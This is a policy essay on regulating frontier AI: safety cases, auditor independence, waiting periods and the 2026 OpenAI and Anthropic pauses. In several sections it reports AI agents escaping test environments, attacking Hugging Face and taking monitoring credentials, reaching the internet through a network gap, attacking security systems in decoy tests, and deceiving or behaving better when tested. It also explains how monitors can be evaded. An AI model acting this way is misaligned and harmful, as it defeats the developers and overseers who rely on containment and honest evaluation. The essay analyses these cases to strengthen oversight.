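In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not checked whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

The 1938 law still favoured the company in one respect, because it could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. When a manufacturer applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. She was still asking when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a company could not sell a drug until the FDA had approved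 it, and also required evidence that the drug worked.

Before the 1962 change, a busy or timid reviewer would have let thalidomide onto the market by doing nothing. An AI law that lets a company proceed unless a regulator objects in time would have the same weakness, especially if the regulator has few staff and the company releases a new model every few weeks.

Drug companies provide evidence of safety in stages. Before the first human trial, a company must give the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial, and it may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. The evidence must then get stronger as more people take the drug. Internal deployment of an AI model is a little like an early trial, since the company learns about the model by using it on a small scale. But a model that escapes could harm people who, unlike trial volunteers, never agreed to the risk. A model,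 unlike a drug, might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

Licensing is slow. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that a new drug probably won't work and may not be safe. He wants them to relax that assumption for drugs discovered with AI. For AI models, he wants regulation more like that of aircraft, with models tested before release and the government able to block any that fail.

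### A safety case for using a model inside a company

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers have since adopted it for aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

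*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a set of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In the following invented example, a company wants its engineers to use a new model as a coding agent for three months.

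| Part | What the company writes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model escapes from the company's systems unnoticed is below 1 percent | The claim leaves out another serious harm, such as the model sabotaging safety research |
| Setting | Coding work only, no live internet access, and monitors on every session | An engineer connects a new tool or switches off a monitor |
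| Argument | To escape unnoticed, the model must get past both the isolated environment and the monitors | One weakness disables both barriers |
| Evidence on isolation | Testers told the model to escape 300 times, and it never succeeded | The model held back, or the testers missed a way out |
| Evidence on monitoring | The monitors caught all 300 escape attempts that testers staged | A real attempt would be harder to spot than a staged one |

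If a company tests each barrier 300 times without a failure, it can say with 95 percent confidence only that each barrier fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 attempts. A barrier that fails 1 percent of the time would still pass all 300 trials about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

If the barriers fail independently, the model would get past both at most about once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose the engineers run a million sessions and the model tries to escape in one of every thousand. Over those 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds unnoticed could be as high as 10 percent. The company claimed the chance was below 1 percent, so its safety case fails, even though nothing went wrong in 600 trials. About 1,000 clean trials of each barrier would bring the upper limit just under 1 percent.

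An outsider can check much of this by looking at the recorded number of trials and at access logs, which show whether the model could reach the internet. The company can also use the arithmetic to work out how much more testing it needs, which it could not have learned from a general assurance that its safeguards had performed well.

The rest depends on judgement. Nobody knows how often a new model will try to escape, so the company would have to guess, and guessing a rate ten times lower would make the risk look ten times smaller. Testers also have to judge whether their staged attempts resemble real ones. The barriers may not be independent either. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

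Feakins and colleagues criticise one example of an AI safety case for giving evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without an argument connecting that evidence to the claim. They also object that AI developers typically write the safety case after they have built the model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights only add to the evidence of its safety. The invented company's safety case has the same problem, since it contains nothing about how the company trained the model or whether training rewarded cheating.

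### OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases before training

OpenAI moved towards making safety cases earlier after the July attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had "more evidence of alignment". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. OpenAI had taken on the burden of proof, but it could also decide when it had met that burden.

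On September 28, OpenAI turned this into a general position. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new capabilities emerge unpredictably.

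The guidelines are fairly specific about training but don't cover internal or external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should measure how often a model recognises a test and set a level at which training stops. Developers should also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work, so that the model does not learn to disguise its intentions.

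By November OpenAI had extended the approach to those stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release to outsiders. The reviewers can evidently block a release. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The cancellation is limited evidence of caution, because a model that misleads its users is also a bad product. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

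### Do safety cases encourage their writers to look for support?

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most serious dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 percent of the listed hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, for supporting the work without checking it properly.

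Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this kind of failure, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous results in its favour. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

AI developers seem especially prone to the problem Leveson describes, because their staff already have reasons to prefer the comforting interpretation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has made a similar objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

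Feakins and colleagues accept that a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. But they think Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to how AI developers have used the method. In established industries, engineers identify hazards early, gather evidence about each one during development, and keep revising the safety case until they retire the system. AI developers justify safety cases by pointing to the method's record in nuclear power and aviation. If Feakins and colleagues are right, that record doesn't support a version that leaves out these practices.

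The reply is only partly convincing, since the Nimrod's safety case also came from an established industry. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, easier to understand, and renamed "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on danger. Some AI researchers use "risk case" for a separate document arguing that the system is dangerous, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

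That history is a reason to be careful with the name, but a weak reason to leave out the opposing argument. In the coding-agent example, a second team could get bonuses for finding anything that belongs in the right-hand column, and report it directly to whoever judges the case. The company could also state in advance which results would make it withdraw its claim. Both measures would make it harder for the first team's bias to decide the outcome, though neither would remove that bias.

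### Can anyone write a convincing case for a dangerous model?

Better procedures may not help if nobody knows what a good safety case would contain. Westover (2026) makes this argument against a popular plan for slowing AI development in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under the plan, before a company deploys a model, it must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

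Westover's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.
2. Auditors will therefore have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements.
3. Companies and governments will press them to let development continue.
4. Auditors will therefore probably approve dangerous models, which will then carry a stamp of approval.

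He also thinks the plan could fail if auditors demand too much, which might delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first. Without clear standards, auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

Some invented numbers show how both failures could happen. Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous. Auditors who can't easily tell safe models from dangerous ones, and who feel pressure to approve, let through 90 percent of the safe models and 60 percent of the dangerous ones. About 7 percent of the models they approve are dangerous, so the public learns very little from their approval. Stricter auditors approve only 10 percent of the dangerous models, which lowers the dangerous share of approved models to about 2 percent, but they also block half of the safe models. Auditors need better evidence to make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

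The first premise is plausible, because models can recognise tests and OpenAI admits the difficulty. But it doesn't follow that requiring a safety case would lead to unsafe approvals. If the company bears the burden of proof and nobody can write a convincing case, the company can't proceed with the model. That is close to the result Westover wants, since he favours immediate limits on using AI for AI research. His argument therefore depends on auditors giving in to pressure. The Nimrod's independent adviser is a good example of what he fears, and a company that threatened to move jobs or warned of losing ground to China would put an AI auditor under much more pressure.

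A company that can't make a convincing case for releasing a model to the public might still have a reasonable one for letting 20 researchers use it for a month on computers without an internet connection. Auditors could then approve that limited use without declaring the model safe in general. This works only while the model stays isolated, so it becomes less useful as models get better at breaking into systems.

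Westover also objects to relying on decisions about deployment, because a company can create danger without deploying anything. Spies might steal a model or the methods for building it. He says that waiting until a model becomes dangerous to slow down is like waiting until a car is near a cliff to test the brakes. Companies might also hold back models or skip risky tests to avoid giving auditors evidence against them, and the public would then know less about what the models can do.

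These are good reasons to require evidence earlier and to include a company's security in the safety case. OpenAI's training guidelines and the practice Feakins and colleagues recommend both start before deployment. The worry about hidden evidence is harder to address with any rule that relies on what the company chooses to submit. An auditor would need the power to order tests and enough access to check whether the company had left something out.

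### Amodei's first three principles

OpenAI's safety cases go mainly to people inside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and each can veto it. In their performance reviews, the executives in charge of the run answer for the safety case and any incident. An internal advisory group may also review the company's decisions, with oversight from a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. Giving several people a veto makes a careless approval less likely, but they all work for the same employer and get much of their information from the same staff.

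Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law that would put more of these decisions in outside hands. The first three concern evidence and who judges it. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, describes them in some detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
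- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations with a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside assessors access like an employee's to its models, staff and records, an arrangement Amodei compares to bank supervision.

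In his June essay, Amodei wanted governments to be able to stop or reverse a model's deployment. In November he extended this proposed power to training and internal use, where a developer could lose control of a model it has not released. He still supports using private testers licensed by the government. This could bring in expertise that agencies lack, but it could also let companies choose the most lenient tester.

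Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, agrees with most of this but doubts that the assessments and tests would have "teeth". He asks who would audit a company's risk report and decide whether it was good enough, and says he can't think of a way to specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one document for complying with California's SB 53 but treats another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one. His criticism also applies to testing. All the major laboratories already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test would change little unless the law specified which results block a model's release.

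Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a rival proposal hours after Amodei's essay. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the requirement or what governments would do.

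They also suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed its published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a rule based on such scores would still leave the company assessing itself.

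### What embedded evaluators can see

An outside tester usually receives a finished model and a deadline, while an embedded evaluator stays at the company and can compare what it claims with what its staff do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the tasks Amodei has in mind for these evaluators: checking that the company follows its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing the training process as well as the finished model. In the coding-agent example, an evaluator could find out whether engineers had quietly connected a new tool or whether managers had ignored an alert. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June.

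Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and one result is already public. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. A regulator would want to know this and could hardly have worked it out from the public models.

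According to Diario TI, Anthropic kept much of the evidence behind METR's estimate from the public for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz thinks the laboratories already fail to give evaluators the access an employee would have, because they have intellectual property to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a published list of a company's security weaknesses would help thieves. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides what to keep secret. A law could instead let evaluators see everything and report it to a regulator in confidence, while limiting what they publish.

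Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to see it as its employees do. Amodei's comparison leaves out a precedent from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its supervision of banks. He found in 2009 that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the problem, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes them useful.

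### What the law already allows

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over frontier models of any body considered here. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

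This is much weaker than medicines licensing. A developer must assess its model and notify the Commission, but needs no approval before release. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model goes on sale, and the Commission has to build a case for removing it. A recall also comes too late if the developer has published the model as a downloadable file.

Internal use is an even larger gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the AI Act and California's SB 53, covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A developer following this approach could use a model for months to build its successor and leave much of the formal risk assessment until release.

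American state laws have focused on disclosure. Amodei describes SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, both of which Anthropic supported, as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Developers must therefore produce evidence, but they face no consequence under these laws if it is unconvincing. Amodei supported the laws as a first step when the risks were too unclear for more specific rules, but now thinks they are no longer enough.

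The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. An auditor under a voluntary accord can embarrass a company but can't stop it, and a company that dislikes the audit can leave.

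Liability law applies more widely, but the victim must usually prove, after the harm, that the company failed to take reasonable care. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep this liability alongside new regulation, so that a company couldn't defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the rules. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Lawsuits also couldn't compensate anyone after extinction.

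### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies capture a regulator when they get it to serve their interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and presents the company's warnings as caution.

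Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, made a similar charge against Amodei's November proposals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

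Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. A licensing system would cost it less, relative to its size, than it would cost a new competitor, and customers might take government approval as an endorsement. Diario TI reports that an Anthropic draft bill that came to light in October would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei argued in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the company's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, whatever its essays proposed. A draft bill is better evidence than an essay of what a company would accept, though Anthropic may have changed its mind between October and November.

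A rule isn't wrong just because a company benefits from it. Safety requirements that keep out cheap competitors benefit passengers as well as established airlines. Amodei's proposals would apply only to frontier companies, so a startup like Argil that builds products on existing models would not need a licence. A new company training a frontier model would have to pay for testing, but it would already need billions of dollars for computers and staff.

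Sacks and Westover both fear that the leading companies will capture regulation, but Sacks thinks these companies will get rules that are too strict for everyone else, while Westover thinks they will get auditors who are too lenient. Both could happen under the same law if it required a lot of paperwork that large companies could easily produce but that never stopped a dangerous model. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 could go wrong in this way, because they would have to meet its standards themselves.

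Good experimental evidence shows how to make auditors less lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

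The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution. Few organisations could audit a frontier developer, so there would be fewer auditors to assign at random. The other two changes would be easy to apply to AI. AI companies could pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, and a second team could repeat some of the tests without knowing the first team's results.

### When the regulator is overconfident

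A regulator that is independent of the company can still be wrong about safety. Amodei's model for AI regulation is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing's employees. The plane had a new flight-control system that could push its nose down when one sensor failed, and most pilots did not know the system existed. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and in March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people.

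The FAA had an estimate of the risk and the power to ground the plane, but it seems to have relied too heavily on a temporary measure, an instruction reminding pilots how to respond. AI regulators could make the same mistake with a filter or a monitor, so a company's safeguards need separate evidence that they work, even when the company offers them only as a stopgap.

Regulators can also be too confident that a model is dangerous. Amodei concedes in his June essay that they often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He would let them block models only for four risks (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others), with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. One such protection would be to require regulators to publish their reasons and the standard of proof they applied, and to let companies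 appeal to a court. The judges in the Pfizer case showed how a court can review a regulator's decision without substituting its own judgement for that of the scientists. The company would still have to prove its case, but the regulator couldn't keep raising the standard because the company was out of favour.

Expert testers can estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much of that risk other people should bear. That decision needs an authority those people have some reason to accept as legitimate, and the more people are at risk, the broader that authority should be. Altman and Brockman apparently agree, since they say society must decide how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. An elected legislature has a much better claim to set the acceptable level of risk than a company's board or a group of evaluators.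 But even the US Congress doesn't represent most of the people whom an escaped model or an engineered pandemic could kill, because they live in other countries.

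## What must stop, for how long, and what lets work resume

When a precautionary rule applies and the developer can't show that its model is safe enough, some work has to stop. The developer might only have to stop offering the model without a filter, or everyone might have to stop building more powerful AI. The table lists the main responses in rough order of severity.

| Response | What stops | What continues | Who can lift it, and on what evidence |
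|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Use of the model without them | Training, internal use and release | Usually the developer, if tests show that the model doesn't need them |
| Restricted access | Public use of the model, or of its riskiest functions | Use by approved people | Usually the developer, as it learns how people misuse the model |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build more capable ones | Work with older models, and safety research | It expires by itself unless an agency extends it |
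| Halt to training | Some or all training runs | Existing products and, usually, small experiments | So far the developer, after repairs and tests |
| Cap on research computing | Research that needs more computing power than the cap allows | Service to customers and smaller-scale research | A government, after measuring how fast AI is improving |
| Prohibition | Work on any system above a set level | Use of existing AI | Governments, on evidence that the work would be safe |

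The order applies to measures that last equally long. A two-week halt to training may burden a company less than a waiting period for every model it ever builds.

Each response also needs a condition for ending it. If the condition is too loose, a company can declare it met whatever the evidence shows. If it is too strict to meet, a temporary measure becomes permanent.

### Safeguards and restricted access

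Developers already use the two mildest responses. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to open them later to more people doing defensive work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

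That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a nearly 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the true figure should be lower. Still, a refusal rate is weak evidence for widening access unless the company also shows how the model withstands persistent attackers.

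OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new internal safeguard that makes pausing the default when staff are unsure about an alert. Monitors cover training and tests in which the company's stronger models use tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity. Before this rule, in June, staff judged that a test could continue after an alert, and agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

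The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, which is substantial, but the work can go on. The process for lifting these measures is weak. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's management makes the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

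A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve or build their own successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. A new model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to falsify records, could pass that flaw on to its successor before anyone noticed.

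In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of about 60 to 90 days for frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, reports that the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research aimed at making the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

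The effect on the pace of development depends on how long each generation takes. If a generation takes g days and the wait lasts w days, and no work on the next generation happens during the wait, then:

reduction in pace = w / (g + w)

Suppose a generation takes 120 days. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, lengthens it to 195 days and cuts the pace by 38 percent. A 14-day wait cuts it by 10 percent.

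The real effect would be smaller because researchers can continue with the previous model while they wait for the new one. Suppose they would need 150 days to build the next generation with the old model's help. During a 75-day wait they would do half the work, and with the new model they would finish the rest in 60 days. The total is 135 days, compared with 120 if they had the new model from the start, so the wait cuts the pace by only 11 percent. The table also gives the result if the old model were only half as useful and they would need 240 days with it.

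| Length of wait | Pace lost if no work overlaps | Pace lost if the old model alone would take 240 days | Pace lost if the old model alone would take 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 75 days | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 13% |

A waiting period therefore slows development most when the new model is a much better researcher than the old one, which is also when people have most reason to examine it first. The wait would matter even more if AI made development very fast. If a new model could build its successor in a day, a 75-day wait would still limit development to about five generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to about 24.

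At today's pace, though, waiting periods would not gain much time. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. If each 75-day wait adds 15 days to a generation, gaining a year would take about 24 generations, or about 130 with a 14-day wait. So the stronger argument for a wait is that it gives people time to examine each model, and two weeks may be too short. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after agents were first seen using a message board.

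A company could also get around the rule by using a nearly finished version of a model before training officially ended, or by improving its models in steps too small to count as a large gain. To prevent this, a law could cover unfinished versions and measure each model against the last one that went through the waiting period.

The exemption for safety work is reasonable, since a new model may be the best tool for finding flaws in older ones or in itself. But much safety research also makes models more useful. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks, for example, can also make it better at programming. Anthropic decides which research qualifies for the exemption. Using a new model for security work is also risky, because a misaligned model could weaken the systems meant to contain it.

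A waiting period ends on schedule whatever the model is like, unless someone extends it. Amodei's version, like the American drug law of 1938, lets the company go ahead if the regulator does nothing. The power to extend the wait therefore helps only if the regulator learns of a problem before the deadline. In Anthropic's trial, no outside agency can extend the wait, although Amodei describes the trial as a first step.

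### OpenAI's halts in August and September

OpenAI twice stopped important work on its most capable models in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then considered each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on August 18. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

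OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first so that this work could restart soonest. This order makes sense because a halt that also stops safety research leaves a company no better prepared to resume.

The largest run restarted on August 28, once OpenAI's new safety and security requirements were in place. Ten days earlier, the company had said it was seeking more evidence of alignment. Some of the evidence it then published came from decoy tests, which gave a model very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

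Astra could have failed those tests, so passing them is some evidence that the repairs worked. But OpenAI had designed the tests around an attack it already knew about, and a model may avoid one kind of misbehaviour and still engage in another. OpenAI also wrote the new requirements during the pause, gave no pass mark in either announcement, and decided for itself that it had met them, so it would have passed even if it had sincerely overrated its repairs.

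The second halt began with a smaller incident. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes a training run in which an agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. On September 20, the agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

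The safety case worked as intended here, because OpenAI stopped when an event disproved a stated assumption. OpenAI also permanently abandoned the affected run, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

OpenAI set two conditions for resuming the rest of the work. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company could meet the second condition by doing the tests, whatever the results. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's own agents escaped their test environments during the red-teaming, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

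OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, which more capable models will find easier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's defences during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

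The company announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. Until then, the public had no official word that the industry's best-known halt was over.

### Anthropic's delay and the pledge it gave up

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company weakened that commitment when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

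Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so this exception could cover most situations in which the old pledge would have mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a general pause, but only if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

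When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September Amodei was arguing that the whole industry had to slow down. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January 2027. Small-scale research continues in the meantime.

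Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to improve alignment and protect its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is a poor measure of how serious the issues were, but it suggests there was plenty of work to do.

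Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, though outsiders have only his word for this. If he is right, the delay is a better example of precaution than OpenAI's halts, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong. But the company did have a recent reminder of the danger, since Westover cites an October newspaper report that researchers from a security start-up had got inside Anthropic.

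Anthropic says it will delay pre-training further if its safeguards aren't good enough in January, but the company itself will judge whether they are. An outsider could test how serious it is by asking now which results would make it wait until February.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. OpenAI has similarly promised to slow or stop work whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. Both promises offer little protection against overconfidence, because they depend on the company recognising the danger, and an overconfident company would sincerely believe that it didn't yet need to stop.

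### How much restraint do these pauses show?

OpenAI's two pauses show that frontier developers can stop expensive work at short notice, keep some of it going safely and restart it in stages, which counts against the claim that a halt is impractical. They also show that competition doesn't rule out every voluntary delay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay setting out Altman and Brockman's proposal, says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", though the company gives no figure.

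OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. Neither shows that a company would stop for long enough to lose its position. Amodei calls six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are so close together, but it is a small fraction of the extra year or two he hopes for.

OpenAI's halts were also partly repairs. A factory that shuts down to fix a broken machine gives up little, because it couldn't have run the machine safely anyway. A harder test would be whether the company stayed halted after fixing every problem it knew about, because it worried it had missed others. None of these cases clearly met that test.

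Outsiders also can't measure exactly how much time the companies gave up. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so they don't know how late it was. People hear mostly about the pauses that companies choose to announce, and not about the times managers considered stopping but carried on, so a few announced pauses are little evidence of how often a company stops when it should.

### Lags and limits on research computing

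The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants the US government to impose much longer delays. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options and describes them as tentative.

The simplest precautionary rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Training would stop, but customers would keep their chatbots and coding agents.

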